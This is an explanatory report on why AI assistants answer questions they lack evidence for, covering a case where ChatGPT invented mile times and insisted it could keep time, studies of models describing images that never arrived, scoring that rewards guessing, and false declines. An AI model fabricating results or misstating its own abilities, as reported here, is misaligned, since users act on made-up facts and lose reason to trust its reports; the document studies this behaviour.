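# Questions an AI assistant has no evidence to answer, and whether developers should block them

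## What an assistant can perceive, and which questions fall outside it

An AI assistant, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, is a product that answers people's questions in conversation. It runs on a language model, a program that has learned to produce text from a very large body of existing text. People often ask for things that an assistant has no means of knowing, such as what is in the room, how long a run took, or what a photo shows when no photo arrived. The assistant may confidently answer anyway. An *unsupported answer* is a statement of fact that nothing available to the model supports. Both the model developer, which trains the model, and the operator, which builds a product on someone else's model, can do something about such answers. In this report, "developers" covers both. They can give the assistant access to the missing information, train the model to admit that it cannot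 tell, or block the question before it reaches the model.

In April 2026, for example, a TikTok creator known as Husk told ChatGPT's voice mode that he was going to run a mile and asked it to time him. About five seconds later he said he was back, and ChatGPT gave his time as 10 minutes and 12 seconds, as Sherman (2026) reported in *ChatGPT’s hilarious timer fiasco*. When Husk objected, ChatGPT maintained that the figure was correct. Landymore quotes one of its replies in *Sam Altman Watches Awkwardly As He’s Shown Bizarre ChatGPT Issue*: "I promise I'm giving you the real time". Husk also told ChatGPT that it could admit it if it was unable to time him, but it did not.

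The host of the podcast *Mostly Human* then showed the clip to Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Altman called it a "known issue", said the voice model lacked the tools to start a timer, and guessed that a fix might take another year. Husk played Altman's remarks back to ChatGPT. According to Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Says It'll Take Another Year*, ChatGPT replied that Altman was talking about some other voice models, and added, "I definitely have a time capability." Husk asked it to time another mile and almost immediately claimed to have finished. This time ChatGPT gave a figure of 7 minutes and 42 seconds. OpenAI released a new voice model that July, and *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026) credits it with "a better sense of time".

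Both figures are ordinary times for an amateur running a mile, but they are impossible for these two runs. ChatGPT's account of its own abilities was also unsupported, since a model can describe its tools correctly only if it has been given information about them. Sherman concluded that ChatGPT "was programmed to lie", but nothing in the reports shows that. A missing tool is enough to explain why ChatGPT had no true time to give, but not why it gave a false one.

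### Where an answer can come from

Anthropic, the developer of Claude, teaches users in *How context affects Claude's performance and cost* that an answer has three possible sources: knowledge from training, what the user puts into the conversation, and what the model looks up.

A model picks up facts as a side effect of learning to predict text and stores them in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Its training data ends at a cutoff date, which Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* lists as January 2026 for Claude Opus 4.7 and July 2025 for Claude Haiku 4.5. The data also leaves out nearly everything private or momentary, such as whether a particular stove is on tonight.

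The *context* is everything the model has in front of it when it answers: instructions, conversation, attached files and tool results. Anthropic's *Context windows* compares it to working memory. Users write only part of it. Developers usually begin it with a *system prompt*, standing instructions that come before the user's first message, and these often supply facts that seem like general awareness. For example, Claude's apps can give today's date because Anthropic puts it in the system prompt at the start of every conversation, as the company's *System prompts* explains. The system prompt for Claude Opus 5, quoted in Willison (2026), describes how Anthropic suspended and then restored access to two of its models in the summer of 2026, and states that Claude knows of these events "only from this notice". Without the notice or a search tool, the model would have no basis for answering a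 question about the suspension.

An assistant can also lose information from its context. When a long conversation nears the size limit, Claude's apps replace it with a summary, and Anthropic warns that the summary may lose details. The model may therefore be unable to answer a question about something the user mentioned an hour earlier.

A *tool* is a program the model can call to get information or to act, such as a clock, a search engine or a camera. Its output goes into the context, so the model still has only two stores of information, the weights and the context.

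Time is the clearest case of something that enters neither store by itself. *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World* (2025) describes a model in conversation as alternating between a standby state, in which it waits for input, and an active state, in which it writes. During standby it computes nothing. When a message arrives, the model could infer how long standby lasted only from the message's length or an explicit mention of the time. Husk's request and his announcement that he was back would read much the same after five seconds as after ten minutes. The two runs look alike to the model unless the product writes the clock time into the context.

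*Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues, 2025) measured how much this matters, using 1,864 conversations in which a user asks a question after some time has passed. People judged whether the assistant should fetch fresh information or rely on what it already had, which depends on the subject, since stock prices go stale in minutes and published regulations do not. Models that saw no timestamps scored about 50%, the same as random guessing, and no model reached 65% even with a timestamp on every message. Evidence in the context therefore makes a good answer possible but doesn't ensure that the model uses it. Newer models that can call a clock look better on a simpler task. *Can Agents Keep Up with Time?* (2026) tested what happens when a user resumes an old conversation without giving the date, and four models called the clock tool in 157 of 168 responses.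 The two results are compatible because deciding to check the time is easier than judging what has changed since the last message.

### One question in four set-ups

Suppose someone who has left home asks, "Is my stove on?"

An assistant in a text chat can't see whether a user left the stove on. It might reply that the stove is probably off, and it would usually be right, since most stoves are off at any given moment. The answer would still be unsupported, because the assistant would say the same thing if the stove were on. Its only possible evidence is what the user reports. If the user wrote earlier that they had just turned off the burner, the assistant can remind them.

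If a product uses a *vision-language model*, which takes both images and text as input, the user can attach a photo. A visible flame or lit indicator supports an answer about the moment someone took the photo. If the controls are out of frame, the photo doesn't support even that answer. A photo from this morning also doesn't show what is happening this afternoon.

A live camera gives an assistant current information, but only about what is in view. In March 2026 Google introduced a feature that lets its Gemini model answer questions from live home cameras, as Punto Informatico's *Google Home descrive cosa vedono le telecamere in diretta* (2026) reported. In 9to5Google's *Google Home 'Live Search' uses AI to watch your home*, the reviewer asked whether the oven was on. Gemini replied that it could not check from the camera view alone, which the reviewer rightly called the correct response.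 The reviewer also asked where the two dogs were, and Gemini said they were on the living-room couch, though only one was. The camera could provide evidence for that question, so the mistake was an ordinary error of perception, which is a different problem from having nothing to perceive.

The fourth set-up is a connected stove. Samsung sells cooktops that report to a phone app whether each element is on and at what power. An assistant that can read this status can say whether the stove is on, much as Google's home assistant answers "Which lights are on?" in Google's *Learn more about Ask Home*. The assistant needs both access to the stove and a working connection. In the home-automation software Home Assistant, a model can reach only the devices that the user has exposed to it. Samsung notes that if the Wi-Fi link fails, the cooktop keeps doing whatever it was doing, so an old "off" reading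 is weak evidence that the stove is off now.

The same model could run in all four products. Whether it can answer the stove question depends on the set-up, so a developer cannot tell from the wording alone. A fixed rule to decline the question would suit the text chat, but in the connected kitchen it would produce a *false decline*, in which the assistant declines a question it could have answered properly.

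### Sorting the questions that fall outside

An *out-of-scope question* is one that the assistant lacks the sense, input, tool or information to answer, or one that falls outside the purpose its operator gave it. These two kinds are rather different, so the table below lists the second, the *off-purpose question*, in its own row.

| Kind | What is lacking | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No sense | Any channel for that sort of evidence | "Is my stove on?" in a text-only chat |
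| Missing input | The particular item, though the channel exists | "What does this photo show?" with no photo attached |
| Missing tool | A program that would measure or fetch the answer | "Time my mile" with no clock |
| Missing information | The fact itself, in the weights, the context and anything the tools can find | "Who is the CEO?" when the search results describe only the company's products |
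| Off-purpose | Only the operator's permission | A cake recipe, requested from a bank's assistant |

When input is missing, a model can give a particularly misleading reply, such as a detailed description of a photo it never received. Such a reply is a *mirage*, whether the missing input is an image or something else.

The CEO example comes from *RefusalBench* (2025), which tests whether models decline questions that the documents they are given cannot answer. It also covers a subtler case, in which the documents contain some relevant information but not enough. For example, a user asks for the average salary at a firm of fifty people, and the documents give only two salaries. A model can easily average those two, but the result would be worthless.

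The kinds overlap. Altman attributed the problem with Husk's request to a missing tool, but one could equally say that the voice model had no sense of time. von Recum, Schnabl and colleagues (2024) had the same difficulty sorting refusals into 16 categories in *Cannot or Should Not?*, and gave up on making the categories exclusive. One of their examples, a request for a video showing π to 10<sup>30</sup> digits, one digit per frame, exceeds both what a model can calculate and the formats it can produce. In practice, it helps to ask what smallest addition would make the question answerable. The problem is missing input if attaching the photo would be enough, and a missing tool if the model needs a clock.

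For some questions, no such addition exists. Von Recum and colleagues count facts that nobody has, such as the outcome of a future event, as missing information, and the assistant can only describe the uncertainty about them. They also have a category for missing skills, as when a calculation is too hard for the model. That category has no row in the table because a model that has all the numbers and gets the sum wrong doesn't lack evidence.

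The researchers mainly distinguish between what a model *cannot* do and what it *should not* do. They put off-purpose questions under "should not", in a category called "Chain of Command", which covers tasks the developer's system prompt forbids. Most public training datasets contain no system prompts, so the researchers had little material on this category and left it out of their labelled data.

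Blocking off-topic questions serves a different purpose from blocking questions the assistant has no evidence to answer. A bank's assistant might give an excellent cake recipe, but the operator may still have good enough reason to block the request, because it didn't intend the product for that. If a user asks about their stove in a text chat, the harm is to the user, who may act on something the assistant made up. An operator's success in keeping a bank assistant to banking is therefore weak evidence about whether anyone can reliably catch questions the assistant has no evidence to answer.

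### The CoCoNot taxonomy

A broader and well-developed sorting appeared in 2024. Brahman, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *The Art of Saying No*, argued that research on refusal had concentrated too much on unsafe requests, and proposed five categories of request with which a model should not simply comply. Their dataset, CoCoNot (short for "contextually, comply not"), follows these categories. Ai2's *Broadening the scope of noncompliance* (2024), a summary from the research institute behind the work, explains them roughly as follows:

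- Incomplete requests rest on a false assumption ("When did George Orwell write 'Tom Sawyer'?") or leave out something the model needs. The model should correct the assumption or ask.
- Unsupported requests go beyond the model's limits. They may concern events outside the period its training data covers, or call for a kind of output it cannot produce, such as a diagram from a model that only writes text.
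- Indeterminate requests have no single correct answer, as with "What's the best country?"
- Humanizing requests treat the model as a person, for example by asking what being human is like for it.
- Unsafe requests risk harm, such as dangerous misinformation or a violation of privacy.

CoCoNot's categories only partly match the table above. Its unsupported requests include much of what the table calls "no sense", "missing tool" and "missing information". ("Unsupported" here describes the request, not an answer that lacks evidence.) A question about a photo that never arrived is closest to an incomplete request. Indeterminate requests mostly fall outside the table, since no camera or search result would establish which country is best. CoCoNot has no category for off-purpose questions. The operator's purpose matters mainly for humanizing requests, where Ai2 allows that the operator of a role-playing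 product may want its model to speak as a person.

CoCoNot also provided early evidence that learning to refuse dangerous requests does not teach a model to recognise its own limits. On 1,000 test prompts, Ai2 found that models complied least with unsafe and indeterminate requests and most with incomplete and unsupported ones, at rates as high as 30% even for GPT-4, then among the strongest models. Ai2 attributed the good results on unsafe requests to explicit safety training. The rates are a poor guide to current models, since the tests used models from 2024 and further training had already narrowed the gap at the time. The finding that a model can learn to refuse dangerous requests without learning to recognise its limits is more likely to hold.

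### Refusing, declining and blocking

A dangerous request differs from all the kinds in the table, though the reply may also begin with "I can't". When someone asks for instructions to make a weapon, the model may well have the information, but the developer does not want it passed on. Adding a sensor or a document makes a question without evidence answerable, but it does not make a weapon request acceptable.

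In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 200 harmful prompts to each of 16 models and sorted the refusals by the reason given. About 70% appealed to ethics, 23% gave no reason, 6% cited rules or policy, and only 1% cited a lack of capacity, which includes missing access, tools or knowledge. Because all the prompts were harmful, the study doesn't show how the same models would word a reply about the stove. It does suggest that if a developer counts all refusals together, most of them will not be admissions of ignorance.

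After describing Husk's video, Landymore asks of the voice model, "why is it even allowed to field a prompt asking for one?", and then asks whether it shouldn't candidly turn the request down. These are two separate remedies. From here on, *decline* means that the model itself replies that it cannot tell, ideally with the reason. Research papers call this abstention. Husk's assistant could have declined by explaining that it had no clock and suggesting the stopwatch on his phone. A *block* is a rule or filter outside the model that stops a question from reaching it or an answer from reaching the user. OpenAI could have blocked the request with a filter that caught phrases like "time me" before they reached the model and returned a fixed notice.

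Such blocks already exist for safety. In 2% of cases in tests by Li and colleagues, an error message showed that a filter had stopped the request. The researchers excluded those cases because the response was not in the model's voice. Filters can also act on a model's output. OpenAI describes safeguards around its 2026 voice model that monitor for unsafe speech as the model produces it and can end the conversation in higher-risk cases.

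An instruction in the system prompt is close to blocking, but it counts as declining because the model still has to apply it. If an operator writes "do not answer questions about the user's surroundings", the model may fail to recognise such a question or to follow the instruction. When Ai2 added a system prompt telling models not to comply with the kinds of request in its taxonomy, the clearest gains were on unsafe and humanizing requests. Results for other kinds were mixed, and compliance occasionally went up. A filter outside the model does not depend on the model's judgment, but its rules have to be kept up to date. A filter against timing questions would keep blocking them even after OpenAI had added a clock.

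## Why assistants answer without evidence

ChatGPT could have told Husk that it had no clock. Researchers have proposed several reasons why a model gives an answer instead. These reasons are compatible, so a single false answer may have more than one cause. The experimental evidence is strongest for questions about images and weakest for assistants' claims about their own abilities.

### Training examples come with their evidence

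A vision-language model learns from examples in which someone asks about an image, and the image is normally there. Ahmed, Miah and colleagues argue in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) that mirages follow from this training. Their argument has two propositions, one about images the model has and one about images it lacks.

Each training example consists of an image V, a question Q and an answer A. The penalty for each example is −log p(A|Q,V), where p(A|Q,V) is the probability the model assigned to the recorded answer. The penalty is zero if that probability is 1 and grows as the probability falls. Training reduces the average penalty, called the loss.

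Even a perfect model can't bring the loss below H(A|Q,V), the uncertainty about the answer that remains once the image and the question are both known. A model that ignores the image can at best learn how often each answer goes with each question, which leaves it with a loss of H(A|Q). Proposition 1 states that ignoring the image therefore costs exactly

H(A|Q) − H(A|Q,V) = I(A;V|Q).

The conditional mutual information on the right-hand side is the information the image adds about the answer once the question is known. If the question nearly determines the answer, the penalty is close to zero.

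Suppose a training set contains many photos of stoves, each with the question "Is the burner on?", and the photo always settles the matter. Suppose also that the answer is "yes" nine times in ten, because people rarely photograph a cold stove. A model that reads the photos can reach a loss of zero. A model that ignores them does best by giving "yes" a probability of 0.9. With logarithms to base 2, it pays 0.15 bits whenever the answer is "yes" and 3.32 bits whenever it is "no", which averages 0.47 bits. The cost depends heavily on how lopsided the answers are:

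| Share of "yes" answers | Cost of ignoring the photo | Accuracy when always answering "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 bit | 50% |
| 90% | 0.47 bits | 90% |
| 99% | 0.08 bits | 99% |

Real questions vary widely in how predictable their answers are. Ahmed and colleagues assembled questions from ten domains, including chest X-rays, scanned documents and video frames. For 46% of the questions, at least one of five models answered correctly without the image. Seeing the image improved accuracy by 1 to 77 percentage points, depending on the domain. In a more extreme example from *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) trained a small text-only model on the questions and answers from a collection of chest X-rays, without the X-rays. On new questions from the same collection, it outscored the leading vision-language models and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average.

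Proposition 1 shows that the loss may do little to stop a model from ignoring images. It doesn't show that real models ignore them, and in the domain with the 77-point gain they plainly don't. Ahmed and colleagues explain that training would lean towards the text because a vision-language model usually starts from a language model that already predicts text well. Early in training, the model can then predict most answers from the text alone, which leaves little error to teach it to use the image.

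Proposition 2 concerns the missing image, and it applies even to a model that reads every image it gets. If no training example lacks its image, then the model's response to an absent image never enters the loss. Nothing in training pushes the model towards "I don't see a photo" or away from "yes". That much is certain, given the premise. Ahmed and colleagues then suppose that the model fills the gap by averaging over the images that its training makes likely for the question:

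p(a|q,∅) = ∫ p(a|q,v) p̂(v|q) dv ≈ p(a|q,v*).

Here ∅ stands for the absent image, p̂(v|q) for the estimated probability of image v given question q, and v* for the most likely image. In the stove example, a model that reads photos perfectly gives "yes" a probability of 1 when the burner is lit and 0 when it isn't. Without a photo, averaging over the possible photos gives 1 × 0.9 + 0 × 0.1 = 0.9, and using only the most likely photo gives 1. These two results are close only when one kind of photo is much more likely than the others. Either way, the model answers that the burner is on, and "no photo arrived" gets no probability because it was never an answer in training.

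The averaging step is an assumption, though some evidence fits it. Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro to describe and diagnose five kinds of medical image, 200 times for each kind, without supplying any images. "Normal" and replies without a diagnosis were among the most common results, but diseases together outnumbered them, and heart attacks and melanoma came up often. Ahmed and colleagues expect this bias toward disease because images get into collections by being noteworthy. But writing about medical images is also mostly about disease, so a model relying only on text would probably show the same bias.

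In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) suspect that in some mirages the model answers from patterns in the wording, while in others it forms an internal stand-in for the image and describes that. They trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of two open models while an image was present. The classifiers predicted whether the model's reply would closely match the one it gave without the image. They did best on radiology questions whose wording offers few clues, and worse where the text often suggests the answer. The researchers take this difference as a sign of two processes, but they call this a hypothesis and leave the causal test to others. Their label is also rough, because it counts a reply as a mirage even when the model read an X-ray correctly but would have guessed the same answer without it.

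A retraining experiment by Ahmed and colleagues gives stronger evidence that the missing examples matter. They trained copies of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model, on different sets of examples, then asked each copy questions paired with a blank or wrong image. A second model judged whether each reply treated the image as if it supported the answer. The original model's replies did so in 45% of cases, and this rose to 96% after further training only on questions with their correct images. Accuracy on correct images also rose, from 49% to 56%, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have seen an improvement.

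Adding blank images to the training data, paired with replies that declined to answer, eliminated mirages on blank images but left the mirage rate on wrong images at 92%. Adding unanswerable questions about correct images still left the overall rate at 77%. The model seems to learn to decline mostly for the kinds of missing evidence it saw in training.

The percentages are probably too high, because people confirmed only about 60% of the judge's mirage verdicts. The jump to 96% may also be partly a matter of style, since instructing the original model to answer directly raised its rate to 90%, and training on short, correct answers could teach the same habit. Even so, the effect of the blank images is hard to explain unless the content of the training examples matters.

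The algebra isn't specific to images, so V could also be a clock reading or the state of a stove. People usually write down how long a run took only when they know, so ordinary text probably contains few examples of someone declining to give a time because they had no clock. However, Ahmed and colleagues tested only images, and the extension to other senses is a plausible guess.

### Facts that follow no pattern

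Models also make up answers to text-only questions when nothing is missing from the prompt. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, then a leading open model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, none in the right season.

They trace such errors to pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict a large body of text. Their argument compares writing true statements with the easier task of recognising them. Any language model can be turned into a classifier by calling a statement valid if the model gives it more than a certain probability. Suppose this classifier sees an even mixture of true statements and randomly chosen false ones, and misjudges a share err<sub>iiv</sub> of them ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"). Then the share of false statements among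 those the model itself generates satisfies

err ≥ 2 × err<sub>iiv</sub> − |V|/|E| − δ.

In this formula, V is the set of valid statements and E is the set of false ones. For birthdays, the ratio |V|/|E| is tiny because each person has 364 wrong dates. δ measures how far the model's probabilities depart from the real frequencies at the classifier's cut-off, and pretraining tends to make it small. Spelling follows patterns, so the classifier makes few errors and the bound is low. If a birthday appears nowhere in the training data, the classifier has no pattern to use and can do no better than a coin toss, which makes err<sub>iiv</sub> about one half and the bound close to 1.

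According to a related theorem, the error rate on facts of that kind after pretraining should be at least about the share of them that appear exactly once in the training data. If a fifth of the birthdays in the data appear only once, the model should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong.

The proofs show that false answers would arise even if every training document were true, but not that they are inevitable in a finished product. A model that replied "I don't know" to everything would make no errors, and OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a plain-language summary of the work, states that models can abstain when uncertain. The theorems also don't strictly cover the stove, because they define an error by the prompt and response alone and leave out facts that depend on anything else. But the state of one person's stove tonight has even less of a pattern in the training data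 than a stranger's birthday.

### Tests that reward guessing

Developers train models further after pretraining, partly to reduce false answers. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual way of scoring models works against this. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability p of being right therefore earns p points on average, while declining earns zero, so guessing raises the expected score even when p is small.

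A penalty for errors changes this. Suppose a wrong answer costs t/(1−t) points, where t is a threshold between 0 and 1 that the test-setter chooses. The expected score for answering is then

p − (1−p) × t/(1−t).

Multiplying by (1−t) gives p(1−t) − (1−p)t, which simplifies to p − t. Answering beats declining exactly when the model's confidence p exceeds t. The table shows what happens to an answer that has a 60% chance of being right:

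| Threshold t | Penalty for an error | Expected score for answering |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (usual scoring) | 0 | 0.6 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 |

(The 2025 paper gives the penalty at 0.75 as 2, which is a slip.)

Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten widely used tests they examined score answers only as right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit, but may still rate "I don't know" below a passable answer with made-up material. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the work, shows how this can distort a comparison. On SimpleQA, a test of factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini scored slightly higher on accuracy than GPT-5-mini. It did so by answering almost every question, and it got more than three quarters wrong.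 GPT-5-mini often declined to answer and made far fewer errors.

The same paper tested a simple safeguard on four leading models of the time, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered a question twice, compared its two answers, and declined to answer if they disagreed. This reduced wrong answers in all four models, but it also reduced correct ones, so a developer judging by accuracy alone would have rejected the safeguard.

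The arithmetic is beyond dispute, but it is less clear how much of the guessing in real products it explains. Kalai and colleagues argue that developers use test scores to choose data, designs and finished models. This is plausible, but they don't measure how much less a model would guess if developers had used other scores. Developers can also train against their own scores, whatever the public leaderboards reward.

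Training experiments provide more direct evidence that rewards affect guessing. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) varied the reward that models received for "I don't know" during reinforcement learning, which strengthens the responses that score well. Moderate rewards for declining significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models. Some of these experiments used mathematics problems, where the model lacks ability more than evidence. They show that changing the reward can reduce guessing, but they are weaker evidence about questions the model has no evidence to answer.

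Human preferences, like the tests, may encourage models to answer without evidence. Developers often train a model on people's judgments of which of two replies is better. According to the 2025 review *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, these judges often prefer fluent, confident answers to hedged ones, and the model learns to sound confident. Someone comparing two replies about a run can't tell whether a stated time is right either, and a definite time looks more helpful than an apology.

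Error penalties would not fix every unsupported answer. If stoves are off 95% of the time, an assistant that always replies "Your stove is off" has an expected score of 0.95 − 0.05 × 9 = 0.5 even with a threshold of 0.9, which is better than declining. The penalty discourages answers that are likely to be wrong, but this answer is likely to be right even though the assistant has no evidence about the user's own stove. Ahmed and colleagues draw the same distinction and want a model to decline when the input doesn't support the question, regardless of how good a guess would be.

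### The push to answer and the push to decline

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traces the point inside Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku at which the model starts to answer or decline. The paper breaks the model's activity down into *features*, patterns that often correspond to a recognisable concept, and maps which features strengthen or suppress which others.

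When asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model apologised that it couldn't find a record of him. The name was unfamiliar, and a group of "can't answer" features produced the apology. Features that respond to almost any conversation between a user and an assistant switch on this group, so declining appears to be the default. When asked the same question about Michael Jordan, the model answered "Basketball", because features for familiar people and known answers suppressed the "can't answer" group.

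The researchers then tested this by manipulating the features. When they activated the "known answer" features during the Batkin question, the model named a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess. When they suppressed those features during the Jordan question, the model sometimes gave replies that suggested uncertainty, such as "Hypothetical".

The default seems to come from training the model as an assistant. Given the text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with no conversation around it, the model continued with "pickleball".

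The mechanism failed when the model was asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher. It named a famous paper that he didn't write. Some of the "known answer" features were weakly active, apparently because the model recognised his name. This was enough to switch off the default of declining to answer, even though recognising a name is different from knowing what the person wrote. When the researchers suppressed these features strongly enough, the model declined.

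This is good evidence about one mechanism in one model, which Anthropic released in 2024. The interventions had to be much stronger than the model's normal activity, and some failed. For instance, activating the "unknown name" features didn't make the model decline the question about Jordan. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that their explanation is incomplete. They also studied names, not missing inputs. If familiarity works the same way elsewhere, which is untested, questions about stoves, chest X-rays and mile runs would be especially risky, because the model has a lot of general information about all three.

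Newer work on other models gives a different picture of the default. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, studied ten open models from five families, using questions with no definite answer and questions whose supporting text was missing. A model assigns a score to every possible next word. The researchers took the highest-scoring word that would begin an answer and the highest-scoring word that would begin a decline, and subtracted the second score from the first:

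Δ(x) = z<sub>c*</sub>(x) − z<sub>a*</sub>(x).

A positive Δ means the model leans towards answering question x. The sign of Δ matched what the model then wrote in 97.6% of cases.

The models leaned towards answering 27% of the unanswerable questions, ranging from 11% for the best model to 41% for the worst. Yet when an unanswerable question was paired with an answerable one, Δ was lower for the unanswerable one about 81% of the time. So the models had some information about which questions they couldn't answer, but often answered anyway.

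A language model processes text in a series of layers. Nguyen and colleagues found that the parts that push towards answering are concentrated in earlier layers, while the parts that push towards declining mostly come later and are often too weak to reverse the result. Strengthening the later parts up to threefold reduced unsupported answers by about a third, but raised false declines by nearly as much. Even a thousandfold increase did not eliminate unsupported answers. Before any intervention, the models already declined 32% of the questions they could have answered, so the problem is that they are poor at telling answerable questions from unanswerable ones, considering the information they have, and not simply that they are too willing to answer.

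Claude 3.5 Haiku declines by default unless familiarity suppresses that default, while in the ten open models the tendency to answer builds up first and the tendency to decline has to overcome it. The studies differ in their models, questions and methods, so both accounts may be right. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) also found differences between models when it tested how well a panel of them recognised names. Some often declined when a name was unfamiliar, while others always produced a confident biography. A developer therefore can't assume that because one model declines by default, another will too.

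On both accounts, a signal of ignorance isn't enough to stop a model from answering. *Toward a Gricean Retreat* (2026) found the same problem with invented people and things. Simple classifiers could detect from a model's internal activity whether it had learned about the subject, but the model favored specific statements either way. The models rarely fell back on a less informative statement that was more likely to be true, as a person unsure of a date might by saying "some time in autumn".

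### What a model can know about its own product

An assistant can also be wrong about its own abilities, as ChatGPT was when it insisted that it could keep time. The experiments above didn't test the explanation below, which is an inference from how such products are built.

A model can draw facts about itself only from its weights and its context, as with any other facts. The text it was first trained on was written before it existed, so what that text says about AI assistants describes earlier products and those of other companies. Its developer can add information in later training, but no single description of the model's inputs would be true in every product that runs it.

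The context can supply information that the weights lack. When a developer connects a tool, the product normally adds a description of it to the context so that the model can call it. Few developers also list the tools that are absent, so the model has to infer that it has no clock from the lack of any mention of one. This resembles the example of the missing photo. If V in Proposition 2 is the list of connected tools, a model that isn't given the list would assume the most likely one. For a voice assistant on a phone, that list would include a timer, because phone assistants have set timers for years. The reports about Husk don't reveal what the voice model's context contained, so it's unclear whether this is what happened to him.

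Once an assistant has given a false time, the figure stays in the context, where it looks just like one from a real clock. When the user objects, the context suggests that the assistant did time the run and doesn't show how it got the number. That could help explain why ChatGPT defended its first answer, although a tendency to stay consistent would produce the same behaviour.

An assistant can also make a false decline, denying an ability it has. For example, a model trained on text about assistants without cameras may respond that it can't see, even when the product has given it a camera. Asking an assistant what it can do is therefore a poor way to find out, because it has no evidence to answer a question like "Do you have a timer?" unless something in its context shows whether it has one.

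### Questions that take the evidence for granted

The question "What does this photo show?" implies that there is a photo. Asadi and colleagues tested how much such wording matters by asking GPT-5.1 questions about images without providing the images. In one version, they asked as if the image were there. In the other, they told the model that there was no image and that it should guess. The model was markedly less accurate when told to guess.

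This is odd if a mirage is only a best guess, since the model had no image either way and should have made the same guess. Asadi and colleagues suggest that the model becomes more cautious when openly told to guess, and behaves as if it had an image when the question presupposes one. The instruction to guess may also have changed how carefully the model worked through the question, and the comparison can't separate the two effects. The comparison also doesn't show that the model would have declined if allowed to, because the prompt demanded an answer. It does show that telling a model an image is missing affects it differently from merely leaving the image out.

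A model has to contradict the user to say that no photo arrived. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the "can't answer" features are active both when the model lacks information and when it corrects the premise of a question, which suggests that the two are connected. Ai2's CoCoNot tests showed that older models were also weak at correcting premises.

Husk's announcement that he was back likewise presupposed that a timer had been running, and the natural reply was a time.

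## Testing how often an assistant answers without evidence

A developer can measure unsupported answers by removing the evidence a question depends on and checking whether the assistant still answers. Researchers and companies have tried this with images, tools, attachments and earlier messages. Published rates of unsupported answers range from about 5% to nearly 100%, because both the models and the tests differ.

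### Images that never arrived

Asadi and colleagues, all at Stanford University, published the best-known test of this kind in March 2026. Their question set, Phantom-0, has ten questions in each of 20 categories, including X-rays, handwriting, birds, circuit diagrams and paintings. Every question refers to an image, but the researchers sent only the text, such as "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?" They added no system prompt and no hint that the image was missing.

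The models, which included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, confidently described the absent image more than 60% of the time on average. Asked which tissue a slide showed, GPT-5 answered kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered heart muscle, and each listed the structures that supposedly identified it. Gemini 3 Pro reported a Texas license plate number in one reply and exactly 98 people in a crowd in another.

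Mirages became much more frequent when models were told that they were helpful vision-language assistants and should base their statements on the visual evidence. With this instruction and no image, most models had mirage rates between 90% and 100%. Such instructions are common because they improve accuracy when there is an image, so an operator who writes a sensible-looking system prompt for an image product may be encouraging mirages.

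Asadi and colleagues also found that the companies' own chat apps reported a missing image more often than the same models did through the API, the direct connection that operators use to build products, presumably because the apps have some safeguard. When the line "Number of attachments: 1" was added to the question, the apps did about as badly as the API. A product could easily add such a line by accident, for instance if it counts a user's attachments before it detects that the upload has failed.

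Gemini 3 Pro mostly diagnosed diseases when asked about nonexistent scans, but its prompts contained the same false line. The experiment therefore shows what can happen when a product wrongly reports that an image is present, and the model might have diagnosed less readily if the prompt had contained only the question. Invented diseases could send people for urgent tests they don't need. GPT-5 made the opposite mistake on Phantom-0, where it wrote a full report on a missing chest X-ray and reported no acute abnormality. This may be more dangerous, since a reassured patient has little reason to check whether the upload worked.

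The 60% figure depends on how the researchers counted. They used GPT-5 to flag replies that mentioned a missing image or showed uncertainty, and counted all other replies as mirages. An empty reply would count as a mirage. A detailed description of a nonexistent X-ray would not, if it ended with "though I may be wrong". The published examples are clearly invented, so I don't expect borderline cases to overturn the main finding, but small differences between models mean little. With ten questions per category, a single reply also changes a category's rate by ten percentage points.

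The wording of a test also affects its results. GPT-5.1's loss of accuracy when told to guess, described above, occurred in most subjects of MMMU-Pro, a set of college-level questions. The model did better in 23 of the 30 subjects when the image was missing without notice than when it was told to guess, worse in five and equally well in two. A test meant to imitate a failed upload therefore has to remove the evidence without telling the model.

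Ordinary accuracy tests don't reveal when an assistant answers without evidence. On MicroVQA, a set of 1,042 multiple-choice questions about microscope images, GPT-5.1 got 61.5% right with the images and 44% right without them. Asadi and colleagues call the second score divided by the first, here about 71%, the *mirage score*. It averaged 70–80% across four models and six question sets. Some of this is luck, since random guessing among five options gets 20% right.

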